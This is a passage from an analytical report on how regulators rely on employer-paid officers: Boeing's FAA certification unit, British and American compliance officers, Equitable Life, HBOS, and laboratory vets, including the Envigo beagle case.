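The FAA soon found that the old problems persisted after the new law. Between May and July 2021, its Boeing office surveyed unit members and interviewed 32 Boeing staff. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, 35 percent of survey respondents voiced concerns about undue influence. That August, Ian Won, the office's acting head, wrote to Boeing that the company's structure strongly influenced how it appointed and managed unit members, which gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence". The company's culture also appeared to discourage members from speaking openly with the FAA.

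One respondent said that Boeing's safety and airworthiness organisation would call the member to a meeting and bring in an expert from the aircraft programme. The expert would explain why the member's position was wrong, and the others would say that the member could make the finding without involving the FAA. The member had to resist this "often". The account describes undue pressure through persistence, without threats, which would probably fall outside the 2020 law's narrow definition of interference. Such pressure is hard to distinguish from the honest technical argument that a certification unit needs, but here the suggestion to leave out the FAA reveals the difference.

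According to Stars and Stripes (2021), Boeing said it took such matters very seriously and was working to improve its processes. The company had already moved the unit's administration away from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise members.

Later survey results suggest that this helped. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* gives results for 2019 and 2022, which the table shows alongside the earlier ones.

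| Year | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Undue pressure, experienced or perceived | 39% |
| 2019 | Interference, encountered or perceived | 40.1% |
| 2021 (FAA survey) | Concerns about undue influence | 35% |
| 2022 | Interference, encountered or perceived | 13.9% |

The fall from 40.1 to 13.9 percent is the best evidence of improvement, and 71 percent of the unit responded in 2022, a much higher rate than in 2016. The FAA's figure is not directly comparable because it measures concern about influence, which is broader than having encountered it. In 2022 almost half the respondents thought interference was becoming less of a problem, and only 5.6 percent thought it was getting worse. Still, 13.9 percent of a unit this size would be well over a hundred people.

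### What the expert panel found in 2024

The review that Congress had ordered ran from March 2023 to February 2024. Its results appeared in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The review panel held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions, and read more than 4,000 pages of company documents. Its members included NASA specialists and several FAA officials, including the manager of the FAA's office for Boeing.

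This is a much broader base of evidence than the FAA had in 2021, but Boeing had some influence over it. Two company contacts handled the panel's requests, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Employees in that position are more likely to hold back complaints than to invent them. The panel also reported most of what it heard as examples, without saying how many people made each point, so its work is better evidence of how pressure operates than of how common it is.

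The panel concluded that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them. They remained particularly in decisions about salary and furlough ranking, the order in which the company would lay people off. Unit members told the panel that after they raised concerns, their managers' behaviour changed or they received new assignments they had not asked for. The panel also thought that making an unwelcome finding could limit a member's career growth.

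A union case from the same year illustrates this. SPEEA (2024), which represents Boeing engineers, said that two unit members received career-damaging performance reviews after resisting heavy pressure from the company. This is the union's own account of a dispute that was still unresolved. Outsiders can't easily judge such cases, because every performance review includes some opinion, and a poor one may be deserved.

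The panel found that Boeing had only partly put the new reporting lines into practice. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. A regulator that checked only the organisation chart would have missed these problems.

Boeing's yearly audit of its unit had a similar weakness. The audit assesses how well each engineer performs the FAA's functions, but the engineer's regular company supervisor, who had authority over the engineer's pay and career, could take part in it. If an engineer had delayed a supervisor's project, that supervisor could help assess whether the decision was sound. The panel asked Boeing and the FAA to consider excluding people outside the unit from these audits.

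The panel asked Boeing for measurements of how its reforms had affected the unit, received none, and concluded that the company was not actively checking whether the reforms worked. The 2022 survey is relevant, but it records only what members notice and are willing to report, and does not show whether their findings were right.

Some of the pressure came through the regulator. FAA employees described cases in which Boeing made agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. This evidence is anecdotal, but the panel that reported it included several FAA officials and had little reason to exaggerate, and earlier evidence is consistent with it. The House Transportation Committee had found that senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection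 on the 787. In an FAA staff survey in 2019 and 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought that external pressure interfered with safety decisions, though only a quarter of the staff invited had replied.

None of the measures aimed at the employer can fix this problem. Pressure on the FAA's managers also weakens unit members, because those who expect the agency to give way have less reason to risk making a report that would anger the company and change nothing.

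The panel and the House committee disagreed about how much unit members should tell the FAA. After the crashes, the committee wanted members to pass on worries about a design even when no rule required it. The panel heard that FAA staff were asking members about matters outside their delegated functions, such as Boeing's control of its suppliers, and recommended that the FAA stop pressing them about such matters. The panel's view has some merit, because colleagues may stop confiding in someone they see as the regulator's informant. But the most important facts about MCAS also lay outside any formal finding. A sensible rule would let the FAA ask members about anything relevant to a design the unit is assessing, and leave the rest of the company's business to the FAA's own inspectors.

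### Alternate weeks

There was still an argument for delegation after the crashes. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* estimates that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. American airlines also had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers were certifying most of their own work. Earlier arrangements probably deserve much of the credit for that record, since most airliners in service then had older designs.

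The FAA took back one function from Boeing, issuing airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, and left the rest of its authorisation in place. It did this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production defects. The FAA first tried to return the function in August 2023, but the plan stalled after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. In a 2024 report, the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the decision to return it. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the FAA had used no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787, while problems with 737 inspections were increasing.

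The second attempt was much better. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. That is a good reason, because some defects are easier to see before the next part covers them. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in its own weeks and in Boeing's. On July 20 it gave Boeing back the job of issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

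Aircraft from neighbouring weeks come from the same factories, workers and suppliers, so with alternating weeks, a gradual improvement in production would affect both sides of the comparison about equally. If Boeing's unit had been approving aircraft that the FAA would have stopped, the trial had some chance of exposing it.

How useful this comparison is depends on what the FAA counted, and its announcement contains no numbers. If the findings were defects that inspectors caught before signing a certificate, similar totals suggest that Boeing's inspectors looked about as hard as the FAA's. But if FAA staff noticed the defects around the factory, similar totals mainly confirm that both groups of aircraft came off the same production lines.

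The rarity of serious defects also makes the comparison difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side certifies 200 aircraft, and that the FAA misses a serious defect on 1 percent of them and Boeing's unit on 2 percent. On average, the FAA would miss two and the unit four. But more than a quarter of the time, the unit would by chance miss no more than the FAA. Eight months of similar results can therefore rule out gross negligence, but not a moderate difference in how often each side misses serious defects.

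Boeing also knew which weeks it was responsible for and that its authority depended on the outcome, so it had a strong reason to be careful. A duplicate inspection, in which a second person checks the same aircraft, would have been a stricter test of the unit's judgement. The FAA will continue its audits and inspections, but with Boeing issuing all the routine certificates, it will have no weeks of its own to compare with Boeing's. Keeping one week in ten, on dates Boeing could not predict, would have taken the FAA little extra work and shown whether the good results lasted.

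Even a perfect result would have applied only to the final check on each aircraft. An inspector at that stage checks whether the aircraft matches an approved design, which is largely a matter of fact. The engineers who approved the 737 MAX's design had to judge how quickly a startled pilot would react. The experiments found that on open questions of this kind, people lean towards the side that hired them. The House committee found no evidence that production faults contributed to either crash. MCAS was part of the approved design, so a flawless final inspection would have passed it. Of the problems that Boeing's representatives kept from the FAA, such an inspection might have caught only the sensor alert that didn't work.

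The July decision does not extend Boeing's power over designs. The company still can't approve the designs of its two newest versions of the aircraft, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, on its own.

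## Appointment and dismissal: compliance officers and actuaries in finance

The FAA must approve each new member of Boeing's certification unit, but Boeing decides what members earn and whether they keep their jobs. British financial regulators have similarly shared power with employers since 2001. American fund regulation gives a board of directors some of the power that the compliance officer's employer would otherwise have over her.

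### Approval by the regulator in Britain

A British bank cannot appoint a head of compliance until the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has approved the person. The same rule applies to the money laundering reporting officer, who decides which staff suspicions to report to the authorities. Both posts fall under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016, as National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) explains. The firm chooses a candidate, checks the person's record and applies to the FCA for approval. The FCA can refuse, and it can later withdraw its approval or ban the person from regulated work.

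The FCA's power over appointments does not let it keep a compliance head in the post. The employer sets the pay and can dismiss her without asking the FCA, subject to ordinary employment law. The firm then has seven business days under the FCA's Handbook to report the departure and the reason for it, so the regulator first hears the employer's account, after the officer has gone. She can give her own account, but has some reason to avoid a quarrel, because any firm that wants to hire her as a senior manager must first get a reference from her old employer.

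In October 2026 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, proposed to give up their vetoes over some senior appointments. The firm would make all the checks itself and notify the regulator. These posts include banks' heads of internal audit and the chairs of their boards' risk and audit committees. The PRA would also stop approving insurers' chief actuaries. The FCA would keep its veto over the heads of compliance and of money laundering reporting. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports that the PRA would receive about 43 percent fewer applications. The changes would take effect in the second half of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary bill.

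Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* think company-led checks could let unsuitable people through. The regulators could still insist on approving an appointment, but only if they already had serious concerns about how the firm was run. Auditors and actuaries are among the people best placed to raise such concerns.

The savings from dropping these approvals are probably modest. The FCA expects firms' yearly compliance costs of £434.5 million to fall by about 53 percent, or roughly £230 million, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). Of that saving, £133 million would come from abolishing a separate yearly check that firms make on less senior staff.

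A smaller change, to the rules on temporary cover, could matter more to compliance heads. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a stand-in can do the job without approval for a time. Until April 2026 the firm had 12 weeks to obtain approval for someone, but it now has 12 weeks to apply, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*. The new proposals would extend this to 18 weeks. If the FCA then took the full two months that the government wants to give it to decide, someone it had never vetted could run compliance for about six months. The vacancy must currently be "reasonably unforeseen", which a firm that had just sacked its compliance head would struggle to show. The FCA would replace this with a looser test of reasonable use.

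### A board between the officer and the employer

An American mutual fund typically has no employees. It hires a company, called an investment adviser, to choose its investments and often to run most of its operations. A board of directors oversees the adviser on the investors' behalf. In 2003 investigators found that some advisers had let favoured clients trade rapidly in and out of funds at other investors' expense. Compliance staff had noticed, but executives had overruled them for business reasons. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded that December by adopting rule 38a-1.

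The rule requires each fund to have a chief compliance officer. The fund's board, including a majority of the directors who are independent of the adviser, must approve her appointment and pay. Only the board can remove her. She reports to it in writing every year and meets the independent directors at least once a year with no managers present. The rule also forbids the adviser and the fund's managers from coercing or misleading her.

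When the SEC adopted the rule, it advised boards to ensure that a compliance chief who had reported a failure still received her customary bonus and cost-of-living increase. This advice addresses quiet forms of retaliation that the American law on interference with aircraft certification staff mostly does not cover. A board can check for them by comparing this year's bonus with last year's.

The SEC expected that the adviser would often employ the fund's compliance chief, and deliberately allowed this. It argued that if she worked only for the fund, she would lose touch with the trading desk and depend on information that the adviser's senior managers had filtered. Managers would also be unlikely to consult an outsider before making a decision. The SEC accepted the conflict of interest so that she would know what the adviser was doing, and used the board to limit the harm.

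The SEC thought the fund's compliance chief would probably hold the same post at the adviser, since the duties overlap. But its parallel rule for advisers requires only that they designate someone competent, with enough authority, and gives no outside board a say in that person's pay or removal. A compliance chief who holds both posts and angers the adviser is therefore protected only in the fund post, even though the adviser is the boss in both.

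The SEC has no veto over the appointment, and rule 38a-1 does not require the fund to tell the agency why a compliance chief has left. The fund's annual census return, Form N-CEN, records only whether the compliance chief has changed. SEC examiners can read the chief's yearly reports to the board, which is more than FDA inspectors ask of a drug laboratory's quality unit, but a report may be many months old by the time they do.

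Another American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, has almost the opposite rule. According to the text reproduced on CustomsMobile, the board or most senior officer of a platform for trading swaps, a type of financial contract, can remove its compliance chief. The platform must then tell the commission within two business days.

| | UK heads of compliance and money laundering reporting | US fund compliance chief | US swap platform compliance chief |
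|---|---|---|---|
| Who can veto the appointment | FCA | Fund's board, with a majority of its independent directors | Nobody outside the platform |
| Who controls pay | Employer | Fund's board must approve it | Employer |
| Who can dismiss | Employer, while the FCA can withdraw approval | Only the fund's board can remove her from the post | Platform's board or senior officer |
| What the regulator learns | Departure and the firm's reason, within seven business days | Change of holder, in a yearly return | Removal, within two business days |

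None of the three regulators can block a dismissal. EU data protection law goes further in one respect by forbidding employers to dismiss data protection officers for doing their job.

### Equitable Life and its actuary

Equitable Life was the world's oldest mutual life insurer, meaning its policyholders owned it. Like other British life insurers, it had to have an "appointed actuary", a statutory officer who valued the company's promises to its customers. The regulator, then the Department of Trade and Industry, largely left the actuary to monitor whether the company was treating policyholders as they could reasonably expect.

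Roy Ranson became Equitable's appointed actuary in 1982. From 1991 to 1997 he was also chief executive, so he was supposed to warn the regulator about management that he himself led.

Much of the trouble concerned Equitable's guarantee that some customers could turn their savings into a pension at a fixed minimum rate, which became valuable when market rates fell. In an invented example, a customer has £80,000 plus a final bonus of £20,000, the guaranteed rate is 10 percent a year and the market rate is 8 percent. The full £100,000 would buy a pension of £8,000 a year at the market rate and should have bought £10,000 under the guarantee. But Equitable cut the bonus of anyone who used the guarantee. If this customer lost the whole bonus, the remaining £80,000 would buy £8,000 a year at the guaranteed rate, so the customer would have gained nothing from the guarantee.

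An inquiry by the judge Lord Penrose, which the minister Ruth Kelly summarised for Parliament in Hansard (2004), found that Ranson did not tell the board about decisions taken between 1983 and 1993 to recover the cost of the guarantees in this way, or about what the practice could cost the other policyholders. Towards the end of 1993 a staff actuary found out how Equitable was handling the guarantees and approached Ranson, who was both the statutory officer and the chief executive.

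Equitable also paid out more in bonuses than its assets could support. Penrose calculated that by the end of 2000 it had paid maturing policies £1.8 billion more than their fair share. In July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that Equitable could not cut the bonuses of customers who used the guarantee. The ruling cost about £1.5 billion. The company closed to new business that December, and in July 2001 it cut the value of its policies. Around 800,000 people lost money, according to *Former Equitable chief hits out at Penrose conclusions*. In 2010 the government put the policyholders' relative losses at £4.3 billion and set aside about £1.5 billion in compensation.

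The former managers disagreed with Penrose. Chris Headdon, who succeeded Ranson as appointed actuary and later ran the company, blamed the court ruling. The Independent's *Penrose report 'deeply flawed', blasts former Equitable chief* records Ranson's attack on Penrose's report and methods. The ruling did set off the crisis, but its £1.5 billion cost was under 5 percent of a £32 billion fund, and Penrose was right to ask why a company of that size could not absorb it.

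The regulator could have stopped the double appointment, because Ranson needed its approval to become chief executive. It gave that approval in June 1991 without insisting that he give up the actuary's post. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government bodies, concluded in 2008 that this had destroyed the regulators' ability to rely on the actuary as a whistle-blower. According to Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Findings of fact*, the regulators did not consider using their powers to remove him from the double role in the six years after they approved him.

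It is less certain that a separate actuary would have saved the company. Penrose traced the management problems back to the early 1980s, when Ranson was already its most powerful executive. Separating the two jobs also did not end the concealment. Equitable was using a reinsurance contract to support its solvency, and Headdon, as appointed actuary, wrote a side letter recording that the contract would be cancelled if claims passed £100 million. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had taken over as regulator, did not see the letter and would have given the contract less weight if it had. Penrose expressed no view on Headdon's intentions.

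Board oversight would have been a poor substitute. Penrose found that the non-executive directors depended so completely on Ranson for actuarial advice that they had almost no influence over the company's actuarial management. A board can dismiss an officer for hiding a problem only if it can find out about the problem another way.

The FSA abolished the appointed actuary at the end of 2004. It gave the main decisions about bonuses and investments to insurers' boards, and divided the actuary's advisory work between two posts. One of these, the with-profits actuary, advises on fairness to customers whose returns depend on bonuses, and cannot sit on the board. This is a sensible correction, because a regulator can check whether someone holds two jobs much more easily than whether they are candid.

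Penrose had also criticised the actuarial profession for resisting firm standards and leaving too much to the appointed actuary's own judgement. After a government review, the Financial Reporting Council took over the oversight of actuaries on a voluntary basis. Ministers later planned to put this oversight into law but dropped the plan in November 2026, according to Professional Pensions' *Government confirms it will not move forward with actuarial regulation reform* (2026).

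The with-profits actuary is also among the posts that the PRA now proposes to stop approving. The PRA would lose a chance to question candidates for a post that was created after the regulator had trusted the wrong person. It would still approve chief executives, so the events of 1991 could not be repeated exactly.

### HBOS and its head of regulatory risk

HBOS, a bank formed in 2001 when Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged, grew fast by lending heavily, especially to property companies. Paul Moore, its head of group regulatory risk, was in charge of checking that the bank followed the FSA's rules. He told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in February 2009 that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture had outrun its controls. James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed him in November 2004. Moore said the woman who took charge of risk afterwards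 came from sales and had never worked as a risk manager.

Moore brought a claim for unfair dismissal as a whistle-blower. HBOS settled it in 2005 on terms that required him to keep quiet, and he said nothing in public until after the bank had failed.

The bank denied that it had punished him for his warnings. It had asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, and it said KPMG had found no merit in his allegations. Crosby also rejected them, although he resigned as deputy chairman of the FSA the week they became public. KPMG's conclusion deserves some weight, because the firm questioned the people involved soon after the events. But KPMG was HBOS's auditor, so it received a large fee from the company whose conduct it was judging.

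No tribunal tested the competing accounts. The FSA saw KPMG's report and did not reopen the case. It therefore learned about the departure of a senior compliance officer largely from an inquiry that his employer had commissioned. Crosby had also been on the FSA's board since the start of 2004, which is unlikely to have encouraged other HBOS staff to take their concerns to the FSA.

HBOS nearly collapsed in the autumn of 2008, and Lloyds TSB took it over with the government's support. In *An accident waiting to happen* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of both houses, found that HBOS's corporate division alone lost about £25 billion on bad loans between 2008 and 2011.

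Given those losses, it is hard to argue that Moore could have saved the bank. His job was regulatory compliance, and many of his examples concerned how branches sold products to ordinary customers. Other people were responsible for the corporate loans that did most of the damage, and much of the worst lending came after he left. The FSA was already worried about the bank's controls before his dismissal and failed to act strongly enough, so one more warning might have changed little.

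The Commission's findings about his successors are more useful to a regulator than the dispute over his dismissal. It found that the heads of group risk lacked experience of managing risk, had less standing than the divisions they were supposed to restrain, and knew that their best chances of promotion were elsewhere in the bank. An officer who hopes to work for the head of corporate lending in two years' time has a reason not to challenge that division, even if nobody threatens them.

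All this happened when Britain's Approved Persons Regime, the forerunner of the present one, already required the FSA to approve the people responsible for compliance and for risk at a bank. The FSA could examine each new appointee but had no say when the bank decided to dismiss one.

### Whether stronger risk officers make banks safer

Two failures cannot show how often a stronger officer would have helped. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013), which studied large American banking groups between 1995 and 2010. It scored each group's risk management on features including whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also looked at how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

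Groups with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and were less exposed to extreme falls in their share price. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower risk and better profits in the next.

Cautious banks may both hire strong risk officers and make safer loans, so Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time. This removes differences between banks that stay constant, but not those that change. If a bank appoints a prudent chief executive who promotes the risk officer and also cuts lending, the method would attribute some of the chief executive's effect to the risk officer. The results are good evidence that a powerful risk officer is a sign of a safer bank, but weaker evidence that forcing a reckless bank to appoint one would make it safe.

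Other studies of the period found similar results. *Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys and colleagues, 2009) found that mortgages defaulted less often at lenders whose risk managers earned more relative to other top executives. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. Both findings are correlations and have much the same weakness.

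In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that American banks made more use of risky new derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. This is the most awkward finding for anyone who wants to create such posts by law. The researchers attribute it partly to other managers feeling less responsible for risk once an expert was in charge of it. They also argue that the new officers promoted ways of measuring risk that encouraged banks to take more of it in pursuit of returns.

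These findings can be reconciled because Pernell and colleagues studied the arrival of an officer, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how much power the officer had. A regulator can easily require a bank to fill a post and can veto the candidate, but the bank controls pay and rank, the features associated with lower risk. None of these studies tested regulatory approval, and they measured losses, risk and returns rather than misconduct. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a money laundering reporting officer with a secure job would report more suspicions.

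### What approval achieves without control of pay and dismissal

A regulator that approves appointments can keep out people who are dishonest or plainly unqualified. It can also refuse to let one person hold incompatible jobs, as the Department of Trade and Industry should have done in 1991. And because it can withdraw its approval, the officer has something to lose by misleading the regulator.

In the reporting condition, the threat of losing approval raises P, the personal penalty for silence, but does not change r, the chance of retaliation, or L, what the officer would lose by it. Officers may also doubt that the regulator would act. According to Mondaq, regulators have yet to bring a case under the Duty of Responsibility, which makes senior managers answerable for failures in their own area.

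Approval is also a poor test of independence. The employer draws up the shortlist, and an agreeable candidate with a clean record and the right qualifications will pass. Abbott and colleagues found that in internal audit, the effect of competence depends on independence, and vice versa. If the same is true of these officers, a regulator that vets only competence may approve a series of able people whose findings it still can't rely on.

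Examining an appointment is probably most valuable when a firm is replacing a compliance head it has just removed. The firm needs the FCA's consent for the successor, and the FCA could refuse to decide until it had privately interviewed the person who left. This would cost little and would not force a firm to keep someone it had good reason to dismiss, but a manager planning to get rid of an awkward officer would know that the regulator would hear both sides. It would work only if settlements left departing officers free to talk and firms could not keep an unapproved stand-in in the job for months.

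Rule 38a-1 protects the officer more while she is still in the post, because someone other than the adviser has to agree before she loses her job or her bonus. That protection depends on directors who are independent of the adviser and know enough to judge a dispute between the adviser and the officer. Equitable's directors had the authority to question Ranson, but almost everything they knew about the company's finances came from him.

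## Authority to stop the work: veterinary and welfare officers in animal research

Compliance heads and actuaries can warn an employer, but the employer usually decides whether to carry on. Laboratories that experiment on animals have officers with similar duties, and a few of these officers can stop an experiment or keep one from starting.

### Who fills the posts

Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 requires a laboratory to hold an establishment licence that names a vet to advise on the animals' health, welfare and treatment. According to *Named Veterinary Surgeons*, by the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons, which regulates the profession, the licence holder nominates the vet, who must belong to the college and have expertise in the species involved. The Home Office, the ministry that issues the licence, enters the vet's name on it.

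That gives the ministry a chance to object, but it probably examines few nominees closely. In 2024 its Animals in Science Regulation Unit made 3,440 amendments to establishment licences, some of which changed named staff. The unit had about eight licensing inspectors, who also assessed applications for research projects.

The licence also names an animal care and welfare officer, commonly a senior technician, who oversees the animals' daily care. At most institutions this officer must approve a plan for each experiment, as Smith, Bussell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Animal research in the UK*. A technician can therefore often block an experiment before it starts. But this power comes from the institution's own procedures, so the institution can take it away.

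The Home Office, rather than either officer, makes the final decision on whether a whole research project may go ahead. An internal committee called the Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body looks at the application first. Its members include scientists, animal care staff, at least one named vet and some lay or independent people, according to the Home Office. The scientist must act on the committee's comments before applying to the Home Office.

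American law lets the research institution itself decide whether an animal experiment may go ahead. Every research facility covered by the Animal Welfare Act must have an animal care committee, which approves or denies each proposed experiment and inspects the premises twice a year. The National Research Council's *Regulation of Animal Research* (2004) puts the usual minimum at five members, including a vet, a scientist, a professional from outside science and someone with no other tie to the institution. The Act does not cover rats, mice and birds bred for research. A private company that uses only those species and takes no federal health funding may therefore have no legal duty to set up a committee.

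Each country's choice has a drawback. Whittaker (2014), in *Animal Research Regulation in Australia*, reports complaints from scientists that the British system leaves decisions to officials who are remote from the work and have little training in ethics. She also thinks central control makes decisions considerably more uniform.

American dealers who breed animals for laboratories must employ an attending veterinarian. The dealer chooses the vet and must give her "appropriate authority" to ensure the animals receive adequate care.

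| Post or body | Who chooses it | Regulator's part | Power over the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK named vet | Licence holder | Enters the name on the licence | Mostly advice, with some powers over individual animals |
| UK animal care and welfare officer | Laboratory | Enters the name on the licence | Approves each study plan at most institutions |
| UK review body | Laboratory | Makes the final decision on projects | Comments on projects before the regulator sees them |
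| US animal care committee | Institution | Inspects the facility | Approves or denies each experiment |
| US attending vet at a breeder | Breeder | Inspects the facility | "Appropriate authority" over veterinary care |

### When the vet and the researcher disagree

A named vet is accountable to the licence holder, but she also has professional duties to the animals, the public and the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons. If an animal's condition worries her, she must tell the researcher responsible for the animal. If she cannot reach the researcher, she must make sure the animal is cared for or, if necessary, humanely killed.

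A vet's authority is clearest when no one is there to disagree with her. If she finds a rat in severe pain on a Saturday and the researcher does not answer the phone, she has to act, and may have the rat killed. If she finds another rat in the same state on Monday, but the researcher is in the room and wants two more days of data, the RCVS expects them, as a rule, to settle the matter through discussion. It adds that the vet may sometimes do well to consult the licence holder, or to consult or notify the Home Office inspector.

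Researchers must obey the project licence, which limits how much an animal may suffer. A vet's advice is hardest to ignore when she can show that the experiment has exceeded a limit.

She has more power after the experiment ends. She supervises the surviving animals and should arrange a humane death for any that fall into poor health and cannot be treated promptly. Vets also effectively have a narrow veto over reuse, because a laboratory may not use an animal in a second experiment unless a vet advises that it has fully recovered from the first.

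The vet decides whether to go to the inspector. Boeing's representatives likewise had no duty to tell the FAA about doubts that fell short of a violation. The vet must also respect her client's confidentiality, which may make her hesitate. But she should keep a written record of her formal advice, and the Home Office can ask for the animals' health records, so a manager who overrules her risks leaving evidence.

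The RCVS also tells named vets to avoid conflicts of interest. Its list includes directorships, large shareholdings, a stake in the outcome of a study and the interests of relatives, but not a salary from the laboratory. Named vets declare their interests to the licence holder and consult the Home Office when in doubt. Some work part-time under contract, with the same legal duties as full-time staff. A vet who earns most of her living elsewhere has less to lose by annoying one laboratory, but she will also see less of its work.

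### Envigo's attending veterinarian

Envigo bred beagles for medical research in Cumberland County, Virginia. The company admitted the main facts of the case in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement*, so they are more certain than most accounts of what goes on inside a firm. The site held about 5,000 dogs, according to the charges attached to the agreement. WTVR's *Company that bred beagles for research in Virginia pleads guilty to neglect* (2024) reports that it had nearly 40 employees to care for the dogs and run the site.

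The site's supervisor had doubts about the attending vet even before the previous owner hired her in 2018. After Envigo took over in 2019, staff complained about her surgery, her supervision of technicians and her absences. In February 2021 the supervisor saw her mishandle operations on five dogs and sent executives a log of concerns. A human resources manager investigated and recommended dismissing her. The executives kept her, and the chief operating officer said it was hard to find a vet for the site. Her direct superior, the head of veterinary services, worked in the United Kingdom. He helped arrange extra support for her, but over years of complaints he never recommended removing her.

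An employer may keep a bad in-house officer, though the usual worry is that it will get rid of a good one. Envigo kept an attending vet whom its own managers thought incompetent, because the law required it to have one and keeping that vet was easier than finding another.

Staff at Envigo also disregarded the vet when she was right. For years, employees had withheld food from nursing dogs for days at a time. The vet, the site's operations manager and government inspectors all told them to stop, but the employees agreed among themselves to continue and falsified the feeding logs for months. Inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) also found that caretakers had put thin dogs on antibiotics without asking the vet, who examined the dogs and stopped the drugs. The inspectors told Envigo to make sure she had adequate authority. In another report, the USDA gave the same instruction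 and recorded 30 dogs with severe dental disease that had not received adequate care.

Inspectors stressed in their reports that staff undermined the vet, while prosecutors put more weight on her lack of skill. Both problems contributed to the painful killing of dogs, some by injection into the heart while they were conscious. More formal power might have helped the vet deal with the staff, but it would not have made up for her lack of skill. She was already supposed to check dogs before Envigo shipped them, but she sometimes did this inadequately, and some customers received sick or dead animals.

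The government was slow to find out. USDA inspectors made a limited visit in August 2019, issued no citations, and did not return until July 2021, when they found violations of 18 provisions. By May 2022 they had issued more than 60 citations, over half of them in the two most serious categories. An Envigo spokesman said in National Geographic's *Hundreds of beagles have died at a major research animal breeding facility* that the company had by then hired a second vet, raised pay and carried out more than 2,700 physical examinations. According to Reuters, inspectors wanted their agency to be tougher on Envigo than its top officials did. In May 2022 federal agents searched the site and seized 445 dogs in acute distress, and Envigo later gave up the rest.

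In June 2024 one Envigo company pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Animal Welfare Act, and another to conspiring to violate the Clean Water Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Animal Breeder Pleads Guilty to Animal Welfare and Pollution Crimes* puts the total payments at more than $35 million, including $22 million in fines. The terms also include an outside monitor to oversee compliance, and Envigo's parent company and its subsidiaries agreed not to breed or sell dogs. The fine for the animal welfare offence was $11 million, about half the legal maximum and roughly what Envigo took in from selling the site's dogs during the offence.

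In May 2026, the vet, who had resigned in April 2022, pleaded guilty to seven counts of animal cruelty. She received a suspended one-year jail sentence and seven years' probation, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Former Indiana veterinarian sentenced to probation for animal cruelty*. Part of the evidence against the site came from an undercover investigation by the campaign group PETA, described in its *GUILTY! Ex-Envigo Vet Sentenced On Cruelty to Animals Charges* (2026).

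### Britain's move from inspections to audits

Britain has come to rely more on laboratories' own staff. In July 2021 the Animals in Science Regulation Unit stopped assigning inspectors to particular laboratories, and it has since replaced its inspections with audits that focus on how a laboratory governs itself. In 2024 it audited 68 establishments, about half the total, ten of them without advance notice. An audit normally takes a day. The unit sees audits more as a way to monitor and educate than to enforce the law.

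These audits uncover few breaches. They found only four of the 146 cases of non-compliance that the unit confirmed and closed in 2024. Laboratories voluntarily reported 101, and another 36 came from the reports that project leaders must file when an experiment has gone beyond its licence, or probably has. About 94 percent of cases therefore began with information from the laboratories. Smith and colleagues note that the named vet and the welfare officer contribute to the compulsory reports, so part of what the regulator knows depends on what those two are willing to write.

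The unit reasonably takes self-reporting as a sign that a laboratory is trying to comply, and it encourages self-reporting by being lenient. Three-quarters of the 146 cases ended with only an inspector's advice. But all the cases came from 45 establishments, and the figures cannot show how many of the other 90 or so had something to report but didn't.

Cruelty Free International's *Continued sharp rise in UK cases of non-compliance with laws protecting animals* (2025) argues that the new audits have not stopped failures of care. Confirmed cases rose from 122 in 2021 to 175 in 2022, then fell to 146 in 2024. These numbers don't settle the argument, because they could also rise or fall with laboratories' willingness to report. The UK government has told Parliament that it is recruiting more inspectors for compliance work.

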